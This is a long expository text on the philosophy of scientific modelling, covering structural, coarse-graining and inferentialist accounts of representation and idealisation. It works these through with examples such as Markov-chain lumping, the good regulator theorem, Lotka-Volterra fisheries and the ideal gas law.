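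It is better to compare the pendulum and its model using a coarser relation. If two swings count as equally long when their periods differ by less than 1 per cent, all swings of up to 20 degrees are equally long, both in the model and in reality, and the map preserves and reflects that relation. This assesses the model's accuracy but doesn't explain why a distortion is useful. Frigg and Nguyen make a similar complaint about the Newtonian model in which the Sun is a perfect sphere. They argue that calling it a failed isomorphism is true but uninformative.

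### Where a target's structure comes from

Isomorphism and homomorphism are relations between structures, but a target system such as a pendulum is a physical object. Structuralists therefore need to say what structure the target has and how it comes to have it.

In the 1960s Patrick Suppes suggested that models represent data models. An astronomer who follows a planet writes down its positions, discards obvious mistakes, averages the rest and perhaps draws a smooth curve through them. The resulting data model is a mathematical object, so a theoretical model can be isomorphic to it. Ghins's example is the planets' orbital periods ordered by "smaller than", with 224.7 days for Venus and 686.98 for Mars.

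An obvious objection is that astronomers want to know about planets, not just about their own tables. An example from particle physics strengthens this objection. Researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, took 290,000 photographs of particle tracks while looking for weak neutral currents, a kind of interaction between particles, and counted roughly 100 as evidence. A laboratory in Chicago looked for the same currents but recorded electrical discharges instead. Frigg and Nguyen, who take the example from James Bogen and James Woodward, point out that the two sets of data had nothing in common, yet both supported the same model. The model contains neutrinos and nucleons, and no part of it is isomorphic to the photographs. To predict the data, physicists had to add a description of the whole experiment.

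Van Fraassen's answer is pragmatic. As Nguyen and Frigg report it, there is no practical difference, for someone using the model, between representing the data and representing the phenomenon. An astronomer who accepts the table as a description of the planets cannot sensibly add that the theory fits the table but may not fit the planets. This seems to describe the astronomer's commitments correctly, but it doesn't show that the table is correct. Another astronomer with better instruments could still find that it is wrong.

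The alternative is to locate the structure in the target itself. Four rabbits in a field are heavier or lighter than one another whether or not anyone weighs them. But some are also parents of others, which gives the same rabbits a different structure, so the modeller must select one of the target's many structures. Ghins replies that selecting a relation doesn't make it less real. Max Tegmark proposes, more radically, that physical things are mathematical structures, which Nguyen and Frigg find hard to accept for rabbits or economies.

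### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a deeper problem in response to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. In 1997 van Fraassen described science in similar terms, as telling us that things stand in relations that are transitive, reflexive and so on, without any further clue about what those relations are. Newman's argument runs as follows.

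1. What we know about the world is only that its objects stand in some relations with a certain pattern.
2. Any set of ordered pairs of objects is a relation, however little the objects have to do with one another. (The same goes for triples and longer tuples.)
3. If a collection V has as many objects as the domain U of a structure, there is a one-to-one function h that pairs them off.
4. We can then copy each relation R of the structure onto the collection, by letting Rⱽ = {⟨h(a), h(b)⟩ : ⟨a, b⟩ ∈ R}.
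5. With these relations, V is isomorphic to the original structure.

It follows that any collection of the right size has the structure, and all that we know about the world is how many things it contains. For instance, a teapot, the Moon and a bus ticket can have the structure of the grandfather, his daughter and her son. We only have to list the pairs ⟨ticket, Moon⟩, ⟨Moon, teapot⟩ and ⟨ticket, teapot⟩ and treat them as a relation. For a simplified model, it is even easier to find a match. If the collection is larger than the model, we can sort its objects into as many groups as the model has elements and copy the relations back to the members, which gives a surjective map that preserves and reflects all of them. (Arguments that any physical system carries out any computation use a similar freedom.)

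Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman and said he had never meant to claim that we know only structure. He allowed that we also know something about which relations are involved, such as those of space and time. Holding only the observable relations fixed is not enough to avoid the problem. Jeffrey Ketland showed in 2004 that, roughly, if a theory amounts only to the claim that some unobserved relations with the right pattern exist, it is true as long as it agrees with all the observations and there is the right number of unobserved things.

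Others reject the second premise and count only natural or causal relations, such as one rod being longer than another. This excludes arbitrary lists of pairs, like the one with the teapot. Critics answer that "natural" and "causal" are not structural terms, so anyone who uses them can no longer claim to know only structure. This is a serious problem for philosophers who think all scientific knowledge is of structure alone, but modellers rarely claim that. The philosopher Alistair Isaac calls it misguided to worry that isomorphisms preserve only the number of objects. He blames the worry on applying a narrow notion from set theory to richer cases in physics and psychology.

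With the rods, for example, we define ≿ by the result of laying two rods side by side before anyone assigns numbers to them. For any assignment of numbers, we could invent a relation on the rods that fits, but it would not tell us which of two rods will stick out when we compare them. Likewise, fitting a capacitor with four times the capacitance should double the circuit's period, and an experimenter can check whether it does.

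## Grouping the states of a system that changes over time

Many models have to show how a system changes, and a model that matches the system at one moment may be wrong about the next. The condition that made doubling a safe rule for the rabbits applies to any system that moves from state to state. Let F be the rule that takes each detailed state to the next, G the simple model's rule, and τ a map that groups the detailed states by assigning each one to a state of the model. The model is exact if

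τ(F(x)) = G(τ(x)) for every detailed state x

On the left, the system takes a step and then we simplify the result. On the right, we simplify first and then the model takes a step. If the two results agree for every starting state, they also agree after any number of steps, because each step starts from matching states. In the previous section's terms, τ is a homomorphism that preserves the operation of taking a step.

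W. Ross Ashby gave a small example in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A machine has five states and follows the rule a → e, b → b, c → a, d → b, e → e. One observer can't tell a from d, or b from e, and so sees only three states: K (a or d), L (c) and M (b or e). K always goes to M, L goes to K, and M stays at M, so this observer can always predict which of the three comes next. Another observer sees only P (a, b or c) and Q (d or e). P changes to Q if the machine is at a, but stays at P if it is at b or c, so no rule based only on P and Q can always predict the next one.

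Ashby described knowledge like the first observer's as partial but "complete within itself". For example, we can know that an odd number times an even number is even without knowing either number. But a correct simplification need not share every property of the system. Ashby mentions a five-state system that always ends in a cycle, although one of its exact two-state simplifications has no cycle. Merging all the states into one always satisfies the condition, but an observer then learns only that the machine still exists.

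### Matching only inputs and outputs

In *Introduction to Systems Modeling Concepts* (2000), the systems theorist Bernard Zeigler distinguishes a system's behaviour from its structure. Behaviour is the relation between the system's inputs over time and its outputs, while structure includes its internal states and how inputs change them. A model can match the behaviour exactly and still fail the condition above.

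Suppose two devices each have a button that turns a wheel by one slot and a lamp that is on whenever the wheel is at an even-numbered slot. One wheel has four slots and the other has six. In both devices, the lamp goes on and off at alternate presses. But no map from the four slots to the six satisfies the condition, because four presses return the small wheel to its starting slot but not the large one. The difference matters when something breaks, since dirt on one contact keeps the lamp off at every fourth press in the first device and at every sixth in the second.

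Both wheels can be simplified to the same two-state machine, in which the lamp is either on or off. Ashby used "model" for this looser relation, in which a simplification of one thing is isomorphic to a simplification of the other. A tin mouse can be a model of a living mouse in this sense, and the less either mouse has to be simplified, the better the model. Ashby noted that the relation is symmetric, so the living mouse is also a model of the tin one. This symmetry makes the relation a poor definition of representation, which is the same objection Goodman raised against likeness.

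### Lumping the states of a Markov chain

Many systems don't have a single next state, only probabilities. In a Markov chain, these probabilities depend on the present state and not on anything earlier. Suppose that the weather in an invented town follows this chain:

| Today | Fine tomorrow | Cloudy tomorrow | Wet tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (fine) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| b (cloudy) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
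| c (wet) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Someone who cares only about fine days might group cloudy and wet days together as "dull". Cloudy and wet days differ in how likely they are to be followed by cloudy or wet weather, but each is followed by a fine day with probability 0.2 and by another dull day with probability 0.8. The grouped weather is therefore exactly a two-state chain, in which a fine day is followed by another fine day with probability 0.6 and by a dull day with probability 0.4.

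The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved when this works. As *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates their theorem, a chain is lumpable for a given grouping if and only if any two states in the same group have the same total probability of moving into each group. This is the condition τ(F(x)) = G(τ(x)) again, where x lists the probabilities of the detailed states and τ adds them up within each group.

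If the row for wet days is instead 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, a wet day leads to a fine one with probability 0.4, while a cloudy day still does so with probability 0.2, so no single probability is right for all dull days. Averaging the two doesn't help, because the mix of cloudy and wet days changes during a dull spell. The first dull day after a fine one is cloudy with probability 0.75, so the probability that the next day is fine is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.25. If the next day is also dull, it is more likely to be wet than the first was, and the probability of a fine day after it rises to about 0.29. In a two-state chain, these two probabilities would have to be equal.

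Grouping either of the other two pairs fails too. Fine and cloudy days are followed by rain with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, and fine and wet days are followed by cloud with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. So no two-state chain made by grouping these states can describe the altered weather exactly.

A forecaster who sees only whether each day is fine or dull can improve the forecast by counting how long the dull spell has lasted. The weather then seems to have a memory, although the full chain has none. Ashby made the same point about machines. An observer who can't see part of a machine may have to use its past behavior to predict what it will do next, so whether the machine has "memory" depends partly on what the observer can see.

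*Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) describes exact groupings (lumpable cases) as rare, and points out that some chains have none except the two extremes of merging every state and merging none. Both extremes have an error of zero, so anyone searching for the grouping with the smallest error has to fix the number of groups in advance.

### How errors grow

If no exact grouping exists, a modeller can use one that is nearly exact, which *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026) calls an approximate lumping. Whether it stays nearly exact depends on how errors build up. Suppose that we can measure the distance between any two states of the simple model. Let e be the largest distance between τ(F(x)) and G(τ(x)) for any x, and suppose that one step of G multiplies the distance between two states by at most L. Each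 step then adds an error of at most e and multiplies the existing error by at most L:

error after n + 1 steps ≤ e + L × (error after n steps)

If the model starts from the correct state, it follows that

error after n steps ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

With e = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the error after 20 steps can be as large as 0.57. With L = 0.5, it stays under 0.02 however long the model runs. The two models are equally accurate over a single step, so testing one-step predictions would not distinguish them.

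*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives a bound of this kind for programs that learn a model of their surroundings and use each prediction as the input for the next. One remedy is to restrict the learned model to a small L, but *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this involves a trade-off. If small differences grow in the system, a model in which they shrink can't be exact.

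The formula gives only an upper limit, which can be far above the actual error. In the two-state model of the altered weather, a fine day follows a dull one with probability 0.3. The correct probability is 0.2 after a cloudy day and 0.4 after a wet one, so e is 0.1. If two forecasts give different probabilities of a fine day today, one step of the model shrinks the difference to 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 times its size, so L is 0.3. The error in the probability of a fine day is therefore at most 0.1/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.14. In the long run it is under 0.006, since the model gives 42.9 per cent fine days and the full chain 42.3 per cent. The model's probability of a fine day is too high after cloudy days and too low after wet ones, and these errors nearly cancel.

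### Why useful groupings exist

The states of a system made of many similar parts can sometimes be grouped exactly. Zeigler, Koertje and Zanni (2024), in *The utility of homomorphism concepts in simulation*, justify grouping on the grounds that the parts are alike and connected in the same way. A simple example is the Ehrenfest model of a gas, which *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) uses to introduce lumpability. The model has n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step we pick a molecule at random and, with probability q, move it to the other chamber. If the first chamber holds z molecules, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n, whichever molecules they are. With 40 molecules, we can replace about 1.1 trillion arrangements with 41 possible counts and lose nothing that affects the count.

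Most systems have parts that differ, and in 1961 the economists Herbert Simon and Albert Ando offered another explanation that applies to them. They studied nearly decomposable systems, which consist of blocks with strong interactions inside each block and weak ones between blocks. Each block soon settles into an internal balance. After that, one can follow the slow changes between blocks without knowing much about what goes on inside them.

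Suppose a fly is in one of two connected rooms, each with a place by the window and a place by the door. Every minute, a fly at the window stays there or moves to the door with equal probability. A fly at the door moves to the window with probability 0.5, moves to the other room's door with probability 0.02, and otherwise stays where it is. Grouping the places by room is not exact, because the fly can leave only from the door, so its chance of leaving depends on where in the room it is. But after a minute or so, it is about equally likely to be at either place in its room, so its chance of leaving is close to 0.01 a minute. If the fly starts at a window, the full four-state chain gives a 65.5 per cent chance that it is in its original room after an hour. A two-state chain that switches rooms with probability 0.01 a minute gives 64.9 per cent.

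The approximation requires the blocks to settle internally long before the differences between them disappear. According to *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, numerical work suggests that the approximation is quite robust when these two times are far apart. If a fly rarely moved between the window and the door, we would have to know where in the room it was.

Simon also argued that we should expect to find such systems. According to *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025), he thought complex things often form from the bottom up, with the strongest interactions first, as when particles form atoms and atoms form molecules. This plausibly explains why chemists can usually ignore what happens inside a nucleus. The argument is weaker for complex systems in general, because people may have had more success studying the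 ones that divide into blocks.

### Levels that predict themselves

Recent work asks when a higher level of description is self-contained. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, compare such levels to software, which a programmer can understand without following the electrons in the computer. Let X be the detailed process and Z the grouped one. Z is informationally closed if

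I(past of X; future of Z) = I(past of Z; future of Z)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, someone who knows the history of Z can't predict its future any better by also learning the details. The original weather chain has this property when we group it into fine and dull days, and the altered chain doesn't.

Computational closure concerns the best predictive theory at each level. Two histories of X belong to the same class, called a causal state, if they give the same probabilities for everything X may do next. The causal states of Z are defined in the same way, using only Z's own histories. Z is computationally closed if we can get its causal states by merging those of X. A scientist could then derive the higher-level theory by simplifying the lower-level one.

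Rosas and colleagues prove that, when Z depends only on the present state of X, informational closure implies computational closure. The converse is false. In one chain with four states, states 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2, and states 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4, with equal probability in each case. If we group 1 and 2 as A and 3 and 4 as B, and all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs looks like tosses of a fair coin. The best theory of the coin has only one causal state, and merging all of X's causal states produces it, so the grouping is computationally closed. But anyone who sees the full state knows whether A or B comes next, so the grouping is not informationally closed. Computational closure alone therefore doesn't show that a model has kept everything relevant to its own predictions.

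Informational closure can also hold for uninteresting reasons. For example, pure noise in part of a system makes that part closed, because no details help to predict it. Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure, in which the history of Z contains all the distinctions in X that matter for the future of Z, and prove it equivalent to informational closure. The word "causal" can mislead, because they say that causal closure guarantees what would happen under interventions only if X leaves nothing relevant out. They also admit that these properties are hard to estimate from data on large systems.

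A symmetry of a Markov chain is a rearrangement of its states that leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. A later paper, *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025), proves that grouping the states that such symmetries turn into one another gives an informationally closed level. In the Ehrenfest model, for example, exchanging two molecules is a symmetry. The paper also tests groupings based on symmetry in Hopfield networks, which store patterns and tend to settle into one of them. In networks of 20 by 20 units that stored the letters G, J and R with all their rotations and reflections, these groupings predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size. This agrees with the theorem, but random groupings are a weak baseline.

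*Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) addresses a similar question about when a few summary quantities are enough to predict how a network will change during training. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, object that consistency between levels isn't enough, because merging every state into one satisfies it. They also require the higher level to improve on the lower one in some stated property. Their framework doesn't determine which property, so the modeller has to choose one that suits their purpose.

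### What a good regulator has to contain

A thermostat is a regulator, a device that responds to a system so as to keep some outcome steady. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove what the title states, and concluded that the brain must form models of its environment. Their theorem is much more modest. The state s of the system and the regulator's response r together determine an outcome z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

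H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, so by this measure a heating system that always keeps a room at 40 degrees is perfect. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function h of the state.

To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state s with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes. Using the response with the likelier outcome more often would make the probabilities of the outcomes more unequal and so lower the entropy. But an optimal regulator already keeps the entropy as low as possible, so all of its responses to s must lead to the same outcome. We can then keep one response for each state and drop the others, which makes the response a function of the state.

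So the simplest optimal regulator never responds to the same state in two different ways. This is a weak requirement for a model. If shutting a skylight keeps the floor dry in all weather, a skylight that is always shut is an optimal regulator, and h assigns "shut" to every kind of weather. Conant and Ashby's definition makes the skylight a model of the weather, even though it can't be used to forecast rain. They also discuss a stricter relation in which the states of two machines correspond at every step, but their theorem uses the weaker one that compares only inputs and outputs. The theorem also doesn't cover every good regulator, since they allow that some optimal regulators are needlessly complex and are not models.

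John Wentworth argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then chose a response, but it need not contain any part that works out the state. He offers a different theorem, which adds a condition under which the regulator must build a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says that the premises of the 1970 good regulator theorem are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

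*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that covers every good regulator, but it changes what having a model means. Whenever an agent can keep itself and its surroundings within a chosen set of good states, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the surroundings, which the agent updates consistently as it receives input. The beliefs may be trivial, and another observer might attribute different ones. This explains how simple artificial creatures can do their tasks without any apparent model, but it gives no reason to expect a detailed model inside a regulator.

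## Inference: what a model lets its user conclude

Inferentialists hold that a model represents a system because people can use it to draw conclusions about that system, whatever the two have in common. Accounts based on similarity or structure instead start from a relation between model and target, and use it to explain how people learn about the target by studying the model. Inferentialism allows for misrepresentation, since people can draw false conclusions as well as true ones. Inferentialists have a harder time explaining why some of the conclusions are true without appealing to similarity or structure.

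### Naming a target

Callender and Cohen (2006), in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, argue that things other than thoughts represent only because of what people think and intend, so stipulation is enough. Paul Revere knew from two lanterns in a Boston church tower that British troops were coming by sea because he and a friend had agreed on the code. In the same way, a diner asked about favourite islands can point to a salt shaker that stands for Madagascar. A fork would have worked equally well, which shows how little a name alone can do.

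This doesn't trouble Callender and Cohen, who treat usefulness as a separate matter. An upturned right hand has roughly the shape of Michigan, so people can use it to show where places in the state are. A left hand could represent Michigan too, though it would usually be a foolish choice. They conclude that similarity is a practical reason for choosing one representation over another, even if the practical aim in science is usually knowledge. Nguyen and Frigg answer that someone still has to explain how models support inferences, whether or not we call the matter practical. That seems right, but Callender and Cohen also fairly complain that we can draw some inference from any object to any other, so inferentialism is empty until its defenders say which inferences count.

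### Denotation, demonstration and interpretation

Hughes (1997), in *Models and Representation*, divides the use of a model in physics into three parts. Elements of the model denote elements of the world, the user demonstrates a result within the model, and the user then interprets that result as a claim about the world. One example is a diagram by Galileo about a body gaining speed steadily from rest.

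In the denotation step, put in modern terms, a vertical line represents the time t, and horizontal lines drawn from it represent the body's speed at each moment. Because the speed grows steadily from zero to v, the horizontal lines fill a right-angled triangle. A second body that moves at the constant speed v/2 gives a rectangle of the same height and half the width. The demonstration step is geometric, since the triangle and the rectangle both have an area of tv/2. In the interpretation step, we read area as distance and conclude that the two bodies travel equally far. A stone that falls for 3 seconds reaches about 29.4 metres per second, so it should fall as far as something moving at a constant 14.7 metres per second for the same time, which is 44.1 metres.

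These steps resemble the counting, doubling and reading off in the rabbit example. Hughes says a model is empirically adequate only if interpretation is the inverse of denotation. If we represent the falling stone in the diagram, work out the distance there and translate the result back, we should get the distance the stone actually falls. For a feather, the geometry is just as good but the conclusion is false, because air resistance soon stops the feather from speeding up.

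Hughes offered the three parts as things to look for in a model, without claiming that every representation has them. Suárez gives two reasons why they can't define representation. The first is that a model of the ether denotes nothing if there is no ether. The second is that demonstration requires someone to carry out the reasoning, but an equation in a book that nobody has opened presumably still represents its target.

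### Suárez's two conditions

In 2004 Suárez proposed two necessary conditions for A to represent B:

1. The representational force of A points towards B.
2. A allows competent and informed people to draw specific inferences about B.

Representational force is A's capacity to lead a competent user to think of B, and it depends on how people intend to use A. A spiral staircase can represent a spring in one lesson and the structure of DNA in another. The second condition excludes arbitrary signs. An engineer can work out a good deal about the Forth Bridge from an engineer's drawing of it. The same drawing could serve as an emblem of Edinburgh, but nobody could learn anything about the city from it that they couldn't learn from another emblem.

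Suárez also imagines two pens on a sheet of paper, where the pens stand for ships and the paper for the sea. Moving the pens shows that the ships' paths may cross and the ships may collide. One could just as easily stipulate that the paper stands for the ships and the pens for the sea, but this would support fewer inferences.

The user must draw the inferences correctly, but the conclusions need not be true. Someone who sees a photograph of Suárez waving a British flag at a royal parade may reasonably but wrongly infer that he is British. Suárez calls a representation true if it licenses no false conclusions, and complete if it also licenses all the true ones. Hardly any model is true by this standard unless we count only the conclusions the modeller intends.

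Suárez declines to explain what gives a model its force or its inferential capacity. His approach follows deflationary theories of truth, which hold that there is little more to say about truth in general than that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Scientists use similarity to draw some inferences and isomorphism to draw others, and Suárez had argued earlier that neither makes something a representation. He therefore expects no deeper relation common to all representations. He keeps this position in his 2024 book, *Inference and Representation*, but describes the inferences in more detail. As Hudson (2024) explains in a review, Suárez now distinguishes vertical rules, for reasoning within the model, from horizontal rules, for reasoning from the model to its target.

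Contessa thinks this leaves the connection between representation and inference unexplained, and explains it by the user's interpretation. The user takes the model to denote the target, pairs the relevant objects in the model one to one with those in the target, and does the same for the relevant properties and relations. An inference that a relation holds between objects in the target is valid if and only if the corresponding relation holds between the paired objects in the model.

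The salt shaker lacked an interpretation in this sense. The extra rule about the pepper mill is one, since it pairs "to the right of" with "east of". But interpretations are easy to make: if we pair "to the right of" with "richer than", we can validly draw a conclusion about wealth from the same table, and the interpretation gives us no basis for deciding whether to believe it.

### Five tests of a justified inference

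Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation: An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto*, therefore ask when scientists are justified in drawing a conclusion from a model. Their main example is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra found independently:

dx/dt = αx − βxy
dy/dt = δxy − γy

Here x is the number of prey and y the number of predators. The prey grow at rate α, the predators die or leave at rate γ, and β and δ determine how encounters between the two affect each population. Both numbers rise and fall in cycles, with the predators lagging behind the prey.

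Volterra wanted to understand why predatory fish became relatively more common in the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was little fishing. *Smugglers of reference* (Sartori 2026) describes the result that explains this. Suppose nets remove predators and prey at the same rate ε, which turns α into α − ε and γ into γ + ε. Dividing the first equation by x gives the prey's growth rate per head, α − ε − βy. This rate must average zero over a whole cycle, because x returns to its starting value. The average number of predators is therefore (α − ε)/β, and by the same reasoning the average number of prey is (γ + ε)/δ.

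With α = 1, β = 0.1, γ = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and a fishing rate of ε = 0.2, the average populations are 70 prey and 8 predators. Without fishing, the averages are 50 and 10, so the predators' share of the total rises from about 10 to 17 per cent.

Ecologists also fitted the equations to the Hudson's Bay Company's records of lynx and hare pelts, which show a cycle of about ten years. Some of the fits were so bad that the hare numbers matched the predator equation better than the prey equation, which would imply that the hares were eating the lynx. The table applies the five tests to both conclusions.

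| Test | What it requires | Less fishing raised the predators' share | Hares eat lynx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The conclusion answers a question about the target | Passes: this is what Volterra asked | Passes: ecologists wanted to know what drives the cycle |
| Characterisation | The user has interpreted the model's elements suitably for the inquiry | Passes if nets take both kinds of fish at similar rates | Doubtful: without lynx, the model's hares would multiply for ever |
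| Measurement | Reliable measurements supply the model's values | Not needed for the direction of the change | Doubtful: pelt sales also depend on trappers and prices |
| Derivation | The result follows from the interpreted model | Passes, by the calculation above | Passes: it follows from the fitted equations |
| No defeaters | No fact refutes the conclusion or undercuts the support for it | Passes if nothing else, such as a change of nets, explains the catches | Fails: hares live on plants |

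Unlimited prey growth is just as unrealistic for fish, but it does no harm to the conclusion in that case. Suppose the prey stop growing at 500 even without predators or nets, so that αx becomes αx(1 − x/500). The numbers then settle at 70 prey and 6.6 predators with fishing, and at 50 and 9 without it, so the predators' share still rises when fishing stops. Khalifa and colleagues count an idealisation as harmless when it neither distorts the answers to the relevant questions nor prevents people from answering them.

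They are less clear about measurement. They call all five tests necessary, but also say measurement is needed only when the answer depends on particular values. The second statement is better, because the direction of change in the fish model is the same for any positive rates, as long as ε is less than α.

The last test has a more serious ambiguity about which facts count as defeaters. If every fact counts, a false conclusion always fails, because some fact refutes it, but nobody can be sure in advance that a conclusion passes. If only known facts count, scientists can apply the test, but a false conclusion may pass. Khalifa and colleagues describe the tests as something a scientific community establishes, for example through peer review, which suggests the second reading. On that reading, a conclusion that passes all five tests is justified but may still be false.

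### The smuggling objection

Khalifa and colleagues use the tests to define representation. They hold that a model represents a target if and only if it has justified consequences that answer questions about the target. They call this view thoroughgoing inferentialism because it doesn't presuppose similarity, shared structure or even denotation. They argue that saying a model represents something is like saying that everything Hannah says is true. The speaker endorses Hannah's statements without adding a new one. Someone who says that the equations represent lynx and hares likewise endorses inferences about those animals.

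Critics suspect that inferentialists tacitly assume some relation of representation, and Sartori makes this charge about denotation. Calling the variable x "prey" doesn't connect it to fish in the Adriatic, because the model's prey are an idealised population that reproduces continuously and has no differences of age or size. Asking whether a result is relevant to the Adriatic fish, or whether the idealisations are harmless, requires already taking the model to stand for those fish.

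Khalifa and colleagues answered this charge in advance. They say that scientists pick out the target in ordinary language, and that linking x to the words "rabbit population" relates the model to words, not to rabbits. On their view, saying that x denotes the rabbits means endorsing inferences from x to the rabbits. In *Models, representation, and idealization* (2025), Zamora Bonilla also argues that inferentialism needs no ontological assumptions about denotation.

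This leaves not much to argue about, because both sides accept that people single out a target by some means other than the success of their inferences. Sartori allows that people can establish denotation by decree, even without being aware of it, and Khalifa and colleagues allow that scientists' words refer to the animals.

Sartori's other examples are stronger objections to the definition. Physicists developed the steady-state model of the universe for almost twenty years without knowing whether its predictions were right. Observations of cosmic background radiation contradicted it in the 1960s, but it remained a model of the universe. Physicists can evidently use a model to represent something while its conclusions are still conjectures. The definition also seems to include too much. We can infer from a hammer what sort of hand could hold it, and from Volterra's equations that their author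 knew calculus. If justified answers are enough for representation, the hammer represents the hand and the equations represent Volterra.

### Why some inferences succeed

Once we know what a model is about, we still need to know why some inferences from it succeed. Khalifa and colleagues doubt that calling the term βxy similar to the relationship between predator and prey would help justify an inference. That statement alone adds little, but an ecologist who doubts the conclusion about fishing will check whether the predators do better when prey are plentiful and whether the nets catch both predators and prey. These checks test whether relations in the equations also hold among the fish.

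An inference can succeed without copying a property from model to target. Nguyen and Frigg return to the shipbuilder, whose model might be a hundredth of the liner's length. To learn about the liner at 10 metres per second, the shipbuilder must tow the model at 1 metre per second, because speed scales with the square root of length. Resistance from making waves scales with the cube of length, so the shipbuilder multiplies the model's wave resistance by a million to get the liner's. Towing the model at the liner's speed would give the wrong answer. Nguyen and Frigg conclude that the reasoning involves much more than proposing a likeness. They grant, however, that the shipbuilder chooses the slower speed so that model and liner make the same pattern of waves. The shipbuilder can follow the scaling rules without thinking about that likeness, but it is part of why they work.

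Contessa's account ties inference to structure more directly. Its rule lets the user infer that a relation holds in the target if and only if its counterpart holds in the model. These inferences all yield true conclusions exactly when the user's one-to-one pairing is an isomorphism between the chosen parts of model and target. Khalifa and colleagues accept a similar connection, but they treat homomorphisms between model and target as a consequence of justified inferences. That is a plausible account of how scientists discover a match, but it doesn't explain why the inferences succeed, since the small hull and the large one would make matching waves whether or not anyone drew conclusions from them.

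Hudson finds the same problem in Suárez's book. Suárez admits that the numbers of predators and prey in the Adriatic might fit Volterra's equations by accident, so the fit alone doesn't explain the numbers. To Hudson, looking for an explanation in the world sounds like giving up inferentialism. That criticism is fair only if inferentialism is meant to explain a model's success as well as what makes it a representation. An accidental fit would matter to anyone using the equations to decide whether to ban fishing, because the equations could match every past catch and still be wrong about what the ban would do.

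## Idealisation: models that distort on purpose

The prey in Volterra's equations would multiply forever if nothing ate them, and ecologists who use the equations know that no real fish could. Such deliberate falsehoods are idealisations. They don't necessarily make a model unfaithful, because a careful user doesn't claim that everything true in the model is also true of the target. But the user needs a way to get from a false statement in the model to a true one about the target, and a reason to trust that method.

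Saying something false is different from leaving something out. The usual equation for a pendulum leaves out the colour of the weight, but it implies nothing false about colour. Sullivan (2024) points out in *SIDEs* that the Tube map not only omits the bends in the tunnels but also draws the tunnels in a layout they don't have. Some falsehoods look like omissions. The pendulum equation has no term for air resistance, so it implies that the pendulum will never stop. When a conclusion depends on a cause, leaving that cause out amounts to saying that its effect is zero.

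### Reasons to distort

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Weisberg wrote that philosophers had discussed idealisation for thirty years without agreeing on what it is or what justifies it. He classified idealisations by what scientists are doing when they introduce them.

Scientists often idealise because they want a problem they can solve now, and they expect to correct the model later. In 1985 Ernan McMullin called this Galilean idealisation. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) discusses his example, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which holds the nucleus still and ignores relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld soon added relativity, which refined Bohr's energies only slightly but also predicted the fine structure that physicists had observed in hydrogen's spectrum. McMullin thought that a model which improves when corrected this way must have been partly right.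 But a successful correction vindicates only part of a model. Sommerfeld's version kept Bohr's orbits, which quantum mechanics later discarded.

Critics reply that nobody can correct everything, and Potochnik adds that scientists often don't try. Luo and Chua agree that a complete description is out of reach, but they argue that comparison with a somewhat more realistic model is enough. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T to the amount of gas n, with R a constant. It treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects both falsehoods:

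(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here *a* allows for the attraction between molecules and *b* for the room they take up. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, the two laws give pressures that differ by 0.4 per cent. In half a litre, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and the van der Waals equation about 40. The comparison shows where the ideal gas law is safe to use, even though the van der Waals equation, which is more accurate, is also idealised.

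Scientists can't always remove idealisations one at a time like this. In *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, Collin Rice argues that some models distort their targets as a whole. Luo and Chua describe another way to check a model in such cases. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, where the theory breaks down. Physicists suspected that the symmetry caused the singularities, but Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities occur without it, under much more general conditions.

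A minimal model includes only the factors that make a difference to the behaviour being studied, and its makers may never intend to correct its distortions. Michael Strevens interprets the ideal gas law this way. The law sets the forces between molecules to zero, which on his reading shows that they hardly matter at low pressure. A more accurate equation would obscure this. A scientist can therefore keep a false assumption as a permanent part of an explanation, even if another scientist uses the same assumption only as a temporary convenience.

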